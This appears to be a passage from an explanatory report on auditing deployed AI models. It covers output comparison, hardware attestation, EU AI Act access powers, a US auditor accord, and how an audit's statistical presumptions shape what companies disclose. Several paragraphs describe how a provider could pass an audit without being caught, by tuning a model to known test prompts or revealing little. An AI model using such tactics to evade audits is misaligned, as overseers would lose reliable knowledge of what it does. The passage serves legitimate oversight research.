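| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | 163 | 8.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | None | 223 | 7.2% |

The model names with dates are supposed to refer to fixed versions. But a new code shows only that something in the serving configuration differed, which might be the hardware or software rather than the weights. OpenAI doesn't document exactly what the code covers. The experiment shows that the code can't prove a model's identity, but it doesn't show that the models changed. OpenAI has since deprecated the field and left it out of its newer interface.

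### Checking which weights an API serves

An auditor who holds the weights can run them and compare the outputs with the API's. Suppose the audited file gives "yes" a probability of 73% after some prompt, and a version with rounded weights gives 68%. With 100 queries to the API, the standard error is 4.4 percentage points, too large to tell the two apart. With 1,000 queries it is 1.4 points, and the difference is clear. The auditor has to use the same system prompt and decoding options as the company, because different settings could also cause a mismatch.

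Such tests distinguish different models quite easily. Ristea and Mavroudis cite a method that used eight prompts to identify which of 42 model versions was answering, with over 95% accuracy. Small changes to one model are harder to detect, since the test has to tolerate ordinary variation between servers. Ristea and Mavroudis also cite a study that found software tests unreliable against subtle substitutions. A match is evidence only about behaviour on the tested prompts, and a provider who knew them could tune a new version to pass.

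Attestation, the other approach, requires the company's cooperation:

1. The company runs the model inside protected hardware, a part of the chip that shields the program from interference.
2. When the program starts, the hardware records which weights and settings it has loaded.
3. The hardware ties a signing key to this record, and the program signs each reply with the key.
4. The auditor checks the signature and compares the record with the hash of the audited file.

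This would connect a weight-derived result to the replies that users get. Any change to the recorded configuration changes the record, so a provider can't hide an update by making its outputs resemble the earlier ones. The auditor still has to trust that the company set up the hardware honestly, and components outside the record, such as a separate filter, could change unnoticed. Ristea and Mavroudis consider cost the main obstacle because AI companies would need hardware and key management that they don't yet have at commercial scale. A cryptographic proof that a reply came from specific weights could also keep the weights secret, but researchers are still developing such proofs for AI.

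### What the rules grant

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Article 92 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the Commission evaluate such a model and request access through an API or other appropriate technical means, including source code. The article doesn't mention weights, but its wording is broad enough that the Commission could try to request them. As Ristea and Mavroudis point out, the Act assumes an audit stays informative until someone declares a change to the system, an assumption that is doubtful for a service that changes without notice.

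American companies have instead made voluntary commitments, in an agreement dated 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The commitments cover internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire outside auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). An auditor can review a company's controls without running a model, so promising to hire one doesn't commit a company to giving access to weights.

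Companies worry that auditors will leak their models. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors can do white-box work without copying the weights. A company could offer a remote interface that runs the auditor's computations on the model but prevents copying, or let auditors work on its premises, as nuclear inspectors do. Such an interface would allow the training that exposed Cedar.

The rules of an audit also affect how much access a company will want to give. Cen and Alur compare the starting assumption of a statistical test to a legal presumption. Suppose the limit on some failure is 1%, and the auditor sees no failures in 100 independent trials. If the audit presumes that the model complies, the model passes, because nothing contradicts the presumption. If the audit presumes that the model doesn't comply, 100 trials are too few, since by the rule of three the failure rate could still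 be 3%. The company would have to allow about 300 trials, all without a failure, for the model to pass. A company therefore has a reason to open the model up when the audit presumes non-compliance, but does best by revealing little when the audit presumes compliance.
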